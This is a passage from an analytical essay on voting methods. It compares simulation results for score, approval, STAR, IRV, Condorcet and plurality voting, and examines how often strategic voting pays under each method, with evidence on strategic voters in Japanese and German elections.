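| Score | 80.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Approval | 80.5% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Condorcet | 80.5% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| IRV | 80.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Plurality | 80.5% | 76.1% | 71.6% | 67.6% |

With two candidates, all five methods elect the majority's choice. They lose about a fifth of the possible gain over a random pick because a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. Score voting does no better because honest voters stretch their scores to fill the scale. With more candidates, a voter's best and worst options tend to lie nearer the ends of the possible range, so stretching distorts the scores less. Plurality gets worse because its ballots leave out more of what voters think.

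*Election Simulator 3000*, an independent open-source library, supports Smith's figures for honest voters. It reproduces results that Robert Weber published in 1977 for voters with random preferences. The library gives plurality 75.1% with three candidates and 69.9% with four, and the Borda count 86.5% and 89.4%. Smith's regrets convert to 76.1% and 71.6% on the same scale for plurality, and 86.6% and 89.5% for Borda.

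Smith's results for strategic voters are much more open to dispute. In *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, Shentrup converts the results from two of the five-candidate settings into percentages. One setting uses random utilities, and the other bases them partly on the voters' and candidates' positions on two issues.

| Method | Random, honest | Random, strategic | Two issues, honest | Two issues, strategic |
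|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 96.7% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Approval | 86.3% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Condorcet | 85.2% | 42.6% | 85.4% | 41.3% |
| IRV | 78.5% | 39.1% | 76.3% | 39.2% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 39.1% | 62.3% | 39.2% |

IRV and plurality have identical strategic scores because Smith declared candidates 1 and 2 the front-runners regardless of what voters thought of them. Under IRV and the Condorcet method, every strategic voter ranks the front-runner they prefer first and the other last. Smith proves that, except in ties, both methods then elect the same winner as strategic plurality, which is the front-runner the majority prefers.

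The 39% therefore measures the result of picking two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them. Smith tested that procedure as a separate method, and with random utilities its regret was 0.91523, compared with 0.91522 for strategic IRV. Strategic score and approval voters can also support anyone they like better than the average of the two front-runners, so a third candidate can still win when both front-runners are poor.

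Smith considers the theorem "very damning" for the ranked methods. But the strategy it assumes makes sense for methods that add up points, which IRV does not do. An IRV voter whose favourite has no chance can safely rank that candidate first, because the ballot passes to the next choice when the favourite is eliminated. Abandoning the favourite helps only if the favourite might last long enough to eliminate a candidate who would do better in the final round.

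Smith's better argument against IRV doesn't depend on how strategic voters rank the candidates. Terrill Bouricius, an IRV supporter, had argued that voters without polls would find approval voting difficult but would rank candidates honestly under IRV. Smith compared honest IRV voters with approval voters who had no polls and approved every candidate they rated above their average. The approval voters got better results in every setting with more than five voters.

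Smith also added random errors to voters' utilities before they voted, so that they misjudged their own interests. With large errors, 200 honest voters and five candidates, VSE falls to 26% for score voting, 24% for both approval and the Condorcet method, 22% for IRV and 19% for plurality. Score voting still comes first, but the voters' errors reduce VSE by far more than the differences between methods.

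### Where the front-runners come from

Every method did better with honest voters than with strategic ones in all of Smith's settings, as William Poundstone observes in a passage from *Gaming the Vote* reprinted in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*. Quinn's study overturned this result by giving voters a real poll. To create the poll, the program first holds an honest election under the method being tested, then adds random noise to each candidate's result, with the same standard deviation as the results. Quinn's elections had six candidates, and the poll usually identified the right two front-runners.

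In *Simplified VSE graph*, an online discussion of the results, Quinn (2017) called Smith's arbitrary choice of front-runners a mistake. Smith replied that candidates often become front-runners because of fame, money or a party label, citing Donald Trump and Jeb Bush in 2016. Quinn thought Trump's fame had helped people take him seriously, but that they then judged him against the alternatives. Smith also objected that Quinn's voters get different information under each method, because Quinn runs a separate honest election for each one.

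Quinn's noisy polls seem closer to most real campaigns than Smith's random front-runners. Smith's approach is still useful as a worst case, much like the random first polls in Durand and colleagues' simulated campaigns. But it is a poor basis for the claim in *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* that replacing plurality with score voting would bring about as large an improvement as the invention of democracy did. That comparison assumes that plurality with strategic voters performs as badly as it does with random front-runners, and that monarchs are about as good as random candidates.

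With Quinn's polls, approval voting did very well when all voters were strategic, very slightly better when half were, and much worse when all were honest. Shentrup thought the model must have an error. Quinn explained that strategic approval voters in effect hold a runoff between the poll's two leaders, because each voter approves one and not the other, as under the leader rule.

*Should I vote for an independent candidate?* describes a separately written simulation whose results agree with Quinn's. It ran 100,000 elections with 1,000 voters each, in which a primary reduced seven candidates to four. Under plurality, honest voters got results closer to a random pick than to the best possible winner, and strategic voters got more than twice as close to the best as honest voters did. Approval and score voting also did better with strategic voters, while STAR, which already has a runoff, did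 about equally well with both. But the strategic voters knew the top two candidates from an honest election under the same method, so the simulation repeats Quinn's most important assumption in a more favourable form.

Quinn's *A voting theory primer for rationalists* reports that plurality, IRV, approval and score voting consistently rank in that order, from worst to best. However, score voting is no longer the clear overall winner, because methods that resist strategy better can outperform it.

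When every voter was strategic, the order changed and plurality did better than IRV. Quinn warned against taking this result at face value, because the program's IRV strategy suits a voter who is the only strategist. If several candidates could beat the honest IRV winner and everyone uses the strategy, it elects the least popular of them. Quinn thought that ordinary people would never come up with this strategy, whereas an electorate of strategic plurality voters could exist. The all-strategic IRV result therefore shows the effect of a badly coordinated strategy and should not count as a forecast.

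*Candidate Incentive Distributions* argues more generally that simple strategic rules are largely arbitrary and so a poor basis for comparing methods. It also cites estimates that roughly 35% of British voters and 63% to 85% of Japanese voters are strategic. If other voting methods produced similar shares of strategic voters, mixed electorates would be more relevant than fully honest or fully strategic ones.

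Quinn also tested one-sided strategy, in which the poll leader's supporters vote honestly and the runner-up's supporters vote strategically. Quinn thinks this is unlikely in a pure form, because the leader's supporters would probably retaliate once they noticed. In Smith's simulations of uneven strategy, summarized in *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters*, score voting did better than both Condorcet methods and IRV. This is compatible with the harm that one-sided strategy did in the 60/40 example, because average regret can be low even when losses in particular elections are large.

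### How often the difficult elections occur

Quinn sorted the simulated elections into types to show which situations cause trouble for each method. If an election has no majority cycle, the program classifies it by holding an honest plurality vote among the three candidates who do best under a Condorcet method.

| Type | What happens with honest votes | Share of elections |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The Condorcet winner also wins the full plurality election | Almost 50% |
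| Spoiler | The Condorcet winner loses the full plurality election but wins among the top three | About 9% |
| Centre squeeze | The Condorcet winner comes third among the top three | About 9% |
| Chicken dilemma | The winner among the top three is the weakest of them under the Condorcet method | About 7% |
| Condorcet cycle | Majority preferences for first place form a cycle | About 2% |
| Other | None of the above | About 25% |

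IRV does poorly in centre squeezes, like the first section's 40/35/25 election, while most of the other methods do fairly well. Chicken dilemmas are probably harder in real life than in the simulation, because real voters can react to what they expect their allies to do, while Quinn's program sets in advance who is strategic.

A method's overall VSE is roughly the average of its results for each type of election, weighted by how common that type is. Quinn argues that a different voter model would mainly change these weights, so the results can be adjusted for real elections. This adjustment helps IRV. In the database that Clelland cites, IRV missed the Condorcet winner in about 1% of elections, and the Sightline Institute gives a similar estimate. If a centre squeeze lowered IRV's VSE by 40 points, for example, its average would fall by 3.6 points at Quinn's frequency of 9%, but by only 0.4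 points at 1%.

The problem may be larger than it appears in actual elections, because centrists who expect to lose under the existing rules may not run. VSE is calculated for a fixed set of candidates, so it can't measure a method's effect on who runs or how they campaign. It also doesn't measure how hard a method is to understand and administer.

### Naive and viability-aware voters

Wolk, Quinn and Ogren refined the model in their 2023 paper. They divided political issues into groups and sorted voters into clusters within each group, so two people might belong to the same cluster on social questions but different clusters on foreign policy. Their main comparison used 10,000 electorates, each with 5,001 voters and six candidates.

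All the methods now use the same approval poll, which addresses Smith's objection that Quinn's voters had different information under each method. The poll has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, equivalent to a margin of error of about 10 points. "Naive" voters ignore the poll, while "viability-aware" voters use it to estimate each candidate's chance of winning.

Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 6, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and estimates their chances of winning at 10%, 50%, 39% and 1%, so the winner's expected utility is 4.39. For plurality and the ranked methods, the viability-aware voter multiplies each candidate's chance by the difference between that candidate's utility and 4.39. The results are 0.56 for A, 0.81 for B, −1.32 for C and −0.04 for D.

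| Method | Naive ballot | Viability-aware ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | B |
| IRV | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Condorcet | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Approval | A | A and B |

The Condorcet voter ranks the candidates by these numbers, and so puts the dangerous C below D, even though the voter likes D less. The IRV voter ranks B above A but keeps the candidates with negative numbers in their honest order. The approval voter approves everyone worth more than 4.39. Under STAR, viability-aware voters give more 5s and 0s than naive voters do, but try not to give the same score to several candidates who could win.

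STAR and a Condorcet method called Smith/Minimax had the highest VSE. Smith/Minimax considers only the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group, and elects the member whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Approval voting also did notably well under the voter behavior that suited it best.

Viability-aware voting raised VSE under every method where it benefited the voters who used it. Under IRV and Smith/Minimax, honest voters did better than viability-aware ones. Sensible voters would presumably stop using the strategy there, so the naive result is probably the better guide for these two methods.

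The researchers repeated the simulations with 3, 9 and 12 candidates, with perfectly accurate polls, with polls in which nearly everyone cast a bullet vote, and with three other models of voters' preferences. They describe the results as broadly similar. This makes it less likely that STAR succeeded because of a lucky choice of settings, but all the simulations used the same strategic rules.

### What counts as an honest approval ballot

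The voter in the last example approves only A when naive, because the researchers set the honest threshold at 40% of the way from the average candidate to the favourite. This voter's average is 4.25, so the threshold is 6.55, just above B's utility of 6. The basic honest voter in Quinn's 2017 study approved every candidate above the average, and would have approved B too. Quinn labelled this rule "IdealApproval" in the graphs, but noted that it was not ideal for the simulated voters.

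Quinn also tested a version in which 60% of honest voters cast bullet votes and the other 40% approved everyone above their average. In Smith's results for five candidates and random utilities, honest approval voting scores 86.3% if everyone uses the above-average rule, but only 67.6% if everyone casts a bullet vote, which makes it the same as plurality. Honest IRV scores 78.5%, so a large enough share of bullet votes would put approval voting below IRV.

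Approval voting elects better candidates when voters can choose how many to support. In the results that *Election Simulator 3000* reproduces, voters who must each approve exactly two of four candidates achieve 79.9%. Smith's honest approval voters, who can approve as many as they like, achieve 86.6%, also with four candidates. Approval voting therefore does well in simulations partly because the simulated voters use this freedom sensibly, and no simulation can establish whether real voters do the same.

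### Preferences that favour a method

The choice of voter model can also change how the methods rank. In Smith's five-candidate results, approval voting does slightly better than the Condorcet method with random utilities but slightly worse when utilities are based on two issues. With random utilities, all candidates are equally good on average, so results are often unrealistically close and majority cycles are too common. Critics of this model include the political scientist Michel Regenwetter, whom Quinn cites.

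In Smith's issue model, voters prefer candidates who are more extreme than they are, and centrists have no special advantage. The model calculates a candidate's value to a voter by multiplying their positions on each issue, adding up the products and then adding a random number. On a scale from −1 to 1, a voter at 0.5 gets 0.5 from a candidate at 1, but only 0.25 from a candidate at 0.5.

Most other models use distance instead, so voters prefer the candidate closest to them. This favours Condorcet methods if voters are spread symmetrically around a centre. For any two candidates, the line of points equally far from both separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. At least half the voters are on the same side as the centre, and so prefer the candidate closer to it. The candidate closest to the centre therefore wins or ties every head-to-head contest, and is usually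 also the utilitarian winner.

*A Satisficing Voter Model*, a recent simulator by eigentaylor, lets users make voters unsure of their own preferences or too tired to evaluate every candidate. When all voters are strategic and conditions are ideal, approval, score, STAR and the Condorcet method come close to 100%. Eigentaylor warns that this might be a bug, but the model's assumptions may explain it. The program spreads voters evenly around a centre and makes dissatisfaction grow with the square of distance. Total satisfaction then depends only on how far the winner is from the average voter, so with many voters the Condorcet winner is almost always the utilitarian winner too. Any strategy that reliably elects the Condorcet winner would therefore score close to 100%, even if the program has no errors.

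The clusters in Quinn's model are meant to avoid both extremes by allowing some majority cycles, but fewer than random utilities produce. However, Quinn chose the model's settings because the resulting electorates seemed realistic, and did not estimate them from actual voters.

### Researchers who campaign

Many of these simulations come from people who campaign for the methods that do well in them. Smith and Shentrup promote score voting. The Center for Election Science campaigns for approval voting, and its *Research Hub* presents Smith's regret figures to show the advantage of score voting over IRV. According to the Equal Vote Coalition's *Election Accuracy*, Quinn was vice chair of the Center when the 2017 study came out and joined the Coalition's board in 2020. The Coalition promotes STAR, and its executive director, Sara Wolk, is first author on the 2023 paper. In *Why I Currently Only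 Support Approval*, eigentaylor argues for approval voting.

Wolk and colleagues say they did their best not to favour STAR. Quinn had developed the early models before serious campaigning for STAR began, and hoped the results would support methods such as Majority Judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade. The researchers also published their code and tried to keep the model simple, to leave less room for choices that could bias the results. Shentrup invites sceptics to add their own assumptions to Smith's program.

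Quinn's disappointment with median methods is fairly good evidence that the 2017 study was not designed to produce its conclusion. It is weaker evidence about the later paper, whose authors had to write a separate strategy for each method. STAR's supporters had also used Quinn's early simulations to check that a scale from 0 to 5 was fine enough, so STAR's success in similar simulations is not a completely independent test. These concerns don't show that the results are wrong, but they make simulations by people with other loyalties especially valuable.

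### Simulations that favour ranked methods

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) proposes a method that leaves some decisions partly to chance, and compares it with nine others. The simulated voters range from "lazy" ones to groups that plan their strategy together. Average satisfaction was about 0.66 under the majority-based methods and 0.61 under the new method. Strategic voting raised satisfaction overall, and strategic voters gained little more than lazy ones.

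The paper also tested which method the simulated voters would choose when comparing two at a time, and IRV beat all nine others. IRV didn't necessarily produce the most total satisfaction, because a majority may prefer a method that makes them only slightly better off. Bias toward IRV can't explain its success, since the paper was promoting a different method.

The results of *Condorcet Breakdown and Strategic Voting in Simple Election Methods* also favour ranked ballots. The paper finds that IRV misses the Condorcet winner much less often than plurality does. It also estimates how often a group could change the result by "burying" the likely winner, which means placing that candidate lower than the group honestly would. Burying never works under IRV and rarely works under the simple Condorcet method in the study, but opportunities for it are very common under score voting. Score voting is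 also likely to miss the Condorcet winner when the electorate is polarized.

The last result is not a problem for someone who thinks the utilitarian winner should be elected, since that candidate is not always the Condorcet winner, as in the second section's 55/45 election. Opportunities for burying are a more serious problem because they allow one-sided victories like B's in the 60/40 election.

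By contrast, Smith's *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting* (2009) proves that with three candidates, approval voting does at least as well on total satisfaction as the best possible ranked method, and score voting does strictly better. This holds for honest voters, strategic voters and any mixture. Unlike a simulation, the proof has no sampling error, but it still depends on a voter model, which assumes random, normally distributed utilities.

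Research published in 2026 has mostly compared ranked methods with each other. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026) includes approval and score voting among its ten systems, but all its voters are honest. McCune and Wilson found that plurality elects the candidate with the lowest total utility far more often than IRV does, and that Condorcet methods generally do best. When voters rank only some of the candidates, IRV and Condorcet methods both elect the lowest-utility candidate more often, and at about the same rate. Condorcet methods also frequently elect the candidate with the fewest first choices, which IRV never does. This is a flaw only if such a candidate shouldn't win, and people disagree about that in a centre squeeze.

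McCune and colleagues' survey-based simulations also showed a smaller Condorcet advantage over IRV when rankings were incomplete. They found that some other ranked methods elected more moderate winners than either IRV or Condorcet methods. Moderation is not the same as satisfaction, but these results suggest that simulations in which every voter ranks every candidate make Condorcet methods look better compared with IRV than they would with real ballots.

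## How often does strategic voting pay under each method?

The simulations in the previous section fix in advance which voters are strategic. Whether real voters would vote strategically depends on how much it would benefit them. Some researchers count the elections in which a group of voters could get a result it prefers by voting strategically. Others calculate how much a strategic voter gains on average, or how much a voter must know before strategy is safe. Voting methods rank differently on each of these measures.

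### Elections that a group could change

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) tested 54 methods in simulated three-candidate elections. In each one, everyone first votes honestly. The program then checks whether the voters who prefer some losing candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else's stay the same.

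Their largest set of elections came from 610 German opinion surveys, in which people rated politicians on a numerical scale. Taking the politicians in each survey three at a time produced 126,637 elections.

| Method | Elections that some group could change |
|---|---|
| IRV | 2.0% |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise IRV | 2.0% |
| Minimax (smallest worst head-to-head defeat) | 15.4% |
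| Plurality | 22.5% |
| Approval | 28.1% |
| Score, ratings stretched to fill the scale | 29.7% |
| Borda count | 37.7% |
| Score, ratings not stretched | 81.9% |

The last figure is so high because honest voters who don't stretch their ratings to fill the scale have a lot of room to exaggerate. When voters do stretch their ratings, score voting is about as vulnerable to strategic voting as approval voting is.

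The approval figure assumes that honest voters approve every candidate they rate at or above their average rating. If they all cast bullet votes instead, the figure would equal plurality's 22.5%, because the honest winners would be the same and a group could do no better than unite behind one candidate.

American survey data and two of the four mathematical models gave similar results. The other two models were less realistic. In one, every ranking was equally likely, and some group could change nearly every election under most methods. Green-Armytage and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Green-Armytage suggesting that the methods rank in much the same order with more than three candidates. STAR was not among the 54 methods.

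These percentages show only how often a group could succeed by voting strategically. They don't reflect how many voters the group would need, which could be a handful or nearly half the electorate, or whether the other side could easily block the attempt.

### Why IRV does well on this count

Suppose B gains a few supporters in the first section's 40/35/25 electorate. Now 36 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 34 rank them B, A, C, and 30 rank them C, B, A. Under IRV, C is eliminated and B beats A by 64 to 36.

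A's supporters would rather A faced C in the final, since A would beat C by 70 to 30. At least five of them would have to vote for C to get B eliminated first, but that would leave A with at most 31 votes, behind B's 34. The 66 voters who don't support B are too few to put both A and C ahead of B.

Under the other methods in the table below, A's supporters can elect A. In the table, honest approval voters approve two candidates, and honest score and STAR voters give their second choice 2 points out of 5.

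| Method | Honest result | What A's supporters can do | New result | Supporters needed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | B 100, A 70, C 30 | Stop approving B | A 70, B 64, C 30 | 31 |
| Score | B 302, A 248, C 150 | Cut B's score to 0 | A 248, B 230, C 150 | 28 |
| STAR | B beats A in the runoff, 64–36 | Give B 0 and C 3 | A beats C in the runoff, 70–30 | 31 |
| Minimax | B beats both rivals | Rank C above B | A has the smallest worst defeat | 35 |
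| IRV | B beats A in the final, 64–36 | Nothing | B still wins | – |

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains this result using the Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate with more than an equal share of first places in every possible set of remaining candidates. This means more than half against any single rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. B qualifies because it has 34 of 100 first places and a majority against each rival.

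No group can defeat a Super Condorcet Winner under IRV by voting strategically. Suppose a group wants to elect X instead. All its members prefer X to the Super Condorcet Winner, so while X is in the race, none of their honest ballots counts for the Super Condorcet Winner. Changing their ballots therefore can't take any votes away from that candidate, who has more than the average number of votes in every round and so never comes last.

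Super Condorcet Winners are common. Durand found them in 94% of cases in a dataset based on Netflix ratings and 96% of cases in a dataset of ranked ballots from political elections. In about 96% of the cases in each dataset, no group could change the IRV result.

Durand also analysed a model in which some voters share one ranking and the rest choose rankings at random. With three candidates and a large electorate, a group can almost always change a plurality result if fewer than one voter in seven shares the common ranking, and almost never if more do. Under IRV, success is very unlikely with any share above zero.

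*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extends the work to the other standard ranked methods, but not to approval, score or STAR. In the Netflix data, which have 3 to 11 candidates, a group could change the IRV result in fewer than 12% of cases, whatever the number of candidates. Minimax and similar Condorcet methods were more vulnerable. Plurality was about as vulnerable as those Condorcet methods with three candidates, but became more vulnerable than them as the number of candidates grew.

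### Deserting a favourite under IRV

In the original 40/35/25 electorate, B has too few first-place votes to be a Super Condorcet Winner. As the first section showed, six of C's supporters can elect B under IRV by ranking B above C, a strategy called "favourite betrayal".

Under approval voting, 16 of these voters must add B if everyone starts with a bullet vote, but they can keep supporting C. Approval voting therefore requires more voters to act, though each makes a smaller change.

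An IRV voter must also predict the order of elimination. Deserting C makes sense only if C would reach the final round and lose. Suppose that 16 of B's 25 supporters ranked C second instead of A. C would then win by 51 to 49 if everyone voted honestly, but B would win if six of C's supporters deserted C for B. Under approval voting, approving B can also make C lose, but it doesn't take a vote away from C in the contest with A.

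A candidate can spare supporters this decision by withdrawing. If C leaves the race, B beats A by 60 to 40, which C's supporters prefer. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that IRV is more likely to reward such withdrawals than the hybrid method that elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

### The average gain from strategy

Wolk and colleagues measure what strategy is worth to a voter with the "pivotal voter strategic incentive". In each simulated election, the members of one group switch to a given strategy one at a time, starting with those who have the most to gain, until the winner changes. The result for that election is the last switcher's gain or loss in utility, divided by the gap in utility between their favourite and their average candidate. If the winner never changes, the result is zero. The incentive is the average result over all the elections.

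In the 40/35/25 election, suppose C's supporters value C at 5, B at 2 and A at 0. The average of these values is 2.33, so the gap between C and the average is 2.67. Under IRV, the sixth supporter to desert C changes the winner from A to B and gains 2, or 75% of the gap. If desertion had no effect in 24 other elections, the average incentive across all 25 would be 3%.

Wolk and colleagues simulated 10,000 elections with 101 voters and six candidates.

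| Method | Strategy | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Desert the favourite for a front-runner | 14% |
| Approval | Approve one front-runner but not the other | 10% |
| Approval with a top-two runoff | The same | 3% |
| IRV | Desert the favourite for a stronger ally | 3% |
| STAR | Raise scores but keep the candidates in honest order | 2% |
| Smith/Minimax | None of those tested | Below zero |

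These figures are gains over naive or viability-aware ballots, whichever did better, so the approval figure doesn't measure the whole difference between strategic and honest voting. The researchers give no figure for plain score voting.

Approval voters who gave their favourite less support than the front-runner they preferred had an incentive of 9.8%, almost as high as the best strategy's. Nearly all of this gain comes from approving only one of the two front-runners. Leaving out the favourite doesn't help, because approving a favourite never hurts the voter under approval voting, but it does little harm when the favourite seldom has a chance of winning.

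Minimax looks much better here than in the German survey elections, where some group could change 15% of the results. (With three candidates, Minimax and Smith/Minimax always elect the same winner.) The two studies measure strategy differently. In the 36/34/30 election, burying B works under Minimax only if at least 35 of A's 36 supporters take part. Green-Armytage and colleagues would count this election as vulnerable, since a perfectly coordinated group could do that. Wolk and colleagues instead test a few simple strategies and include the losses when these go wrong. Burying can backfire badly if B's supporters respond by ranking C above A, because C then beats both rivals and wins.

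Quinn's 2017 study compared how often strategy works for a voter with how often it backfires. According to the Equal Vote Coalition, strategy worked 18 times for every time it backfired under plurality, three times under IRV, and about once under STAR. The Coalition gives no ratios for approval or score voting. These ratios don't measure how often strategy has any effect, so IRV's 3:1 ratio is compatible with the finding that groups can rarely change its results. They also count small and large gains equally.

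### Middle scores and burying under STAR

Unlike plain score voting, STAR gives strategic voters in large elections a reason to use middle scores, because a ballot counts in the runoff only if it scores the two finalists differently.

Suppose a voter likes A best, accepts B and opposes C. A ballot that scores two candidates equally has no effect on a runoff between them, so the voter loses any say between A and B by giving both 5 stars, or between B and C by giving both 0. Giving A 5, B 4 and C 0 provides a full vote in any runoff, and B still gets four fifths of the maximum help in reaching it. Giving B 1 star instead also provides a full vote, but helps B much less against A in the scoring round.

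Voters can therefore still gain by exaggerating, but they have a reason to stop one star short of the ends of the scale. In simulations by Wolk and colleagues, voters gained slightly by giving favourites 5, compromise candidates 4, an opposing front-runner 1 and the last choice 0. They also gained slightly by giving 5s to everyone on their own side and 0s to the rest. On average, they lost more than they gained by deserting a favourite, bullet voting or burying.

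The Equal Vote Coalition argues that burying a second choice makes sense only for voters who are confident that their favourite will reach the runoff but not that it would beat the second choice there. It thinks these beliefs are incompatible, because a favourite who might lose to the second choice could also miss the runoff. The 36/34/30 election is a counterexample. On honest ballots, A beats C by 98 points for the second runoff place, then loses badly to B. A's supporters can elect A by giving B no stars and C three.

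But the Coalition is right that burying is dangerous. Suppose A's supporters give C 4 stars instead of 3, but only 26 of the 36 take part. C then has 254 points, B 250 and A 248, so A misses the runoff. Those 26 ballots count for C, the voters' last choice, and C beats B by 56 to 44. If two more supporters take part, A and C reach the runoff and A wins.

*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) deals with the risk that a strategic vote will overshoot or undershoot. Each voter may know exactly what the group should do, but not how many others will do it.

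### How much a voter must know

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, define safety differently. They consider one voter who knows some of the other ballots and nothing about the rest. A dishonest ballot is safe and profitable if it never leads to a worse result than an honest one, whatever the unknown ballots contain, and sometimes leads to a better one. They find the fewest ballots the voter can know and still have a safe and profitable dishonest one. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, had shown that under many common methods, a voter with no information never has such a ballot.

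Hartman and colleagues studied methods that award points by rank. With 100 voters and three candidates, a plurality voter must know 51 other ballots, because voting for someone other than a favourite is safe only if the favourite has no chance. Under anti-plurality, in which each voter votes against one candidate, 34 ballots can be enough. If 34 people have voted against C, C can win only if A and B each get at least 34 votes against them, which is impossible with only 66 votes left. A voter who ranks C last can then safely vote against B instead.

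Plurality does well on this measure despite its poor results on the others. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) gives an example of the opposite pattern. Suppose a committee keeps its current chair unless every member names the same replacement. With more members than candidates, this rule offers the fewest opportunities for manipulation of any method that uses only first choices, treats voters equally and lets every candidate win in some situation. Yet a member who wants a replacement may need to see only one other ballot to manipulate safely. If that ballot names a different replacement, the member's favourite can't win, so the member can safely name that other person if they would be better than the current chair.

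Yoshimura also proves that for methods that use only first choices, the number of ballots a voter must know can't exceed about half the electorate if the method meets three conditions. It must treat voters equally, elect any candidate whom everyone names, and never make a winner lose because another voter switches to them.

Neither study covers IRV, approval or score voting, but similar reasoning works for approval voting with three candidates. Suppose a voter in an electorate of 100 ranks the candidates A, B, C and would honestly approve A and B. If the voter knows that 50 others approved A and B but not C, then C can get at most 49 approvals, and the voter can safely stop approving B. If the voter knows many fewer ballots, the unknown ones could always produce a close contest between B and C, where dropping B might elect C. Safe strategic voting therefore requires about as much information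 under approval as under plurality.

This measure suits committees better than public elections. Committee members may know exactly how some colleagues will vote, whereas polls give voters a rough idea of the whole electorate. Polls can make a strategic vote worth the risk, but they rarely eliminate the risk.

### Does IRV protect honest voters?

Supporters of IRV can argue that it protects people who vote honestly, because strategists seldom have an opportunity to manipulate the result and must predict the order of elimination to do so. This limits the imbalance of power between strategic and naive voters, which Durand counts among the harms of manipulation.

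In *Simpler Than You Think*, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2026) calculated the fewest extra ballots that would have made each losing candidate win in 110 ranked-choice elections in New York, Alaska and Portland, Oregon. When that number was less than 20% of the vote, the extra ballots always supported that candidate rather than helping a spoiler.

But adding ballots is different from changing existing ones. In the 40/35/25 election, the smallest addition that elects B is 11 ballots for B, which looks straightforward. Six of C's supporters could still elect B by ranking B first instead of C, their favourite. The study therefore shows that campaigns have simple incentives under IRV, but it doesn't show that voters do.

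Critics reply that IRV can give honest voters a poor result even when nobody votes strategically. Wolk and colleagues object that it counts the next choices of voters whose favourites are eliminated early, but not those of voters whose favourite loses in the final round. This is why C's honest supporters end up with A, their last choice, in the 40/35/25 election.

If a majority prefers B to the IRV winner, that majority can elect B by ranking B first. Every centre squeeze is therefore also an election that a group of voters could change by voting strategically. Setting aside cases where voters rate candidates equally, IRV can have missed the Condorcet winner in at most 2% of the German survey elections. This supports IRV's defenders, as does the record of real elections in the previous section, where centre squeezes were much rarer than in Quinn's simulations.

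Laiho (2026) argues in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* that anyone who uses measures of manipulability to promote a voting method should explain what is wrong with strategic voting and show that the measure captures it. The percentage of elections a group could change by voting strategically is a reasonable measure of honest voters' exposure to organized opponents, and IRV does very well on it. It is a poor measure of how often voters must misrepresent their preferences, because it counts withdrawing approval from a second candidate the same as abandoning a favourite.

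The hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the IRV winner, removes the centre squeeze when everyone is honest. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that with three candidates, groups can change its result by voting strategically in exactly the same elections as under IRV. But the hybrid changes who has a reason to do so. In the 40/35/25 election, honest ballots elect A under IRV, and the 60 voters who prefer B to A can elect B only if some of C's supporters rank B first. Under the hybrid, honest ballots elect B, but A's supporters can elect A if 16 of them rank C above B. This creates a majority cycle, so the hybrid elects the IRV winner, A.

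## How do real voters fill in approval and score ballots?

A chance to gain from strategy matters only if voters notice and act on it. Few places use approval or score ballots, so most evidence on how many people vote strategically comes from plurality elections.

### Estimates of the strategic share

*Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) estimates that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters in Japanese general elections are strategic. Yet only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voters chose someone other than their favourite. The second figure is much lower because Kawai and Watanabe count as strategic anyone who considers how their vote would affect a close race. Such voters still vote for their favourite when that candidate is a front-runner, as an honest voter would.

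Election returns don't show how people reasoned, so Kawai and Watanabe compare similar towns in different districts. If two towns are equally liberal, but one is in a liberal district and the other is in a conservative district where the liberal candidate has no chance, honest voters would vote the same way in both. Strategic voters in the second town would move to a centrist, and the size of that shift indicates how many of them there are. The estimate is a range because the same voters can produce different results in the model, depending on who they think can win.

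Voters who desert their favourite can change who governs, even when they are few. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2010 working version) estimates that 2.4% to 5.5% of all voters did so, and that one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats studied if everyone had voted honestly.

Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, finds that about 35% of German voters abandon a favourite who cannot win. Germans cast two votes. The list vote largely determines each party's share of seats, so nearly everyone does best by naming the party they prefer. The candidate vote elects a local representative by plurality, which gives supporters of hopeless candidates a reason to switch. Spenkuch compares the two votes across precincts of the same district, so that a candidate's personal appeal doesn't distort the result. Switching was more common when voters had a tolerable alternative,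 such as the candidate of a likely coalition partner. If no one had switched, about one district in ten would have had a different winner.

The Japanese and German figures measure different things. Suppose 10% of voters in a district prefer candidates who can't win. If 35% of them desert those candidates, only 3.5% of all voters visibly vote strategically, even if many others would have done the same in their position.

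Another German study, Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me*, concludes that at least 9% of voters in one district were strategic. The district voted after the rest of the country in 2005 because a candidate had died, so its voters already knew the results everywhere else. A quirk of the rules meant that one party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes, and Spenkuch based the estimate on how voters responded.

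Most models in the earlier sections assign each voter a fixed type. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, finds that real voters do not divide so neatly, and that neither type explains the main features of the German data. None of these percentages can be applied directly to approval voting. The 35% who desert a hopeless favourite give up voting for that favourite, which approval voting never requires, and some of the other 65% might be willing to approve a second candidate.

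### Four methods in the laboratory

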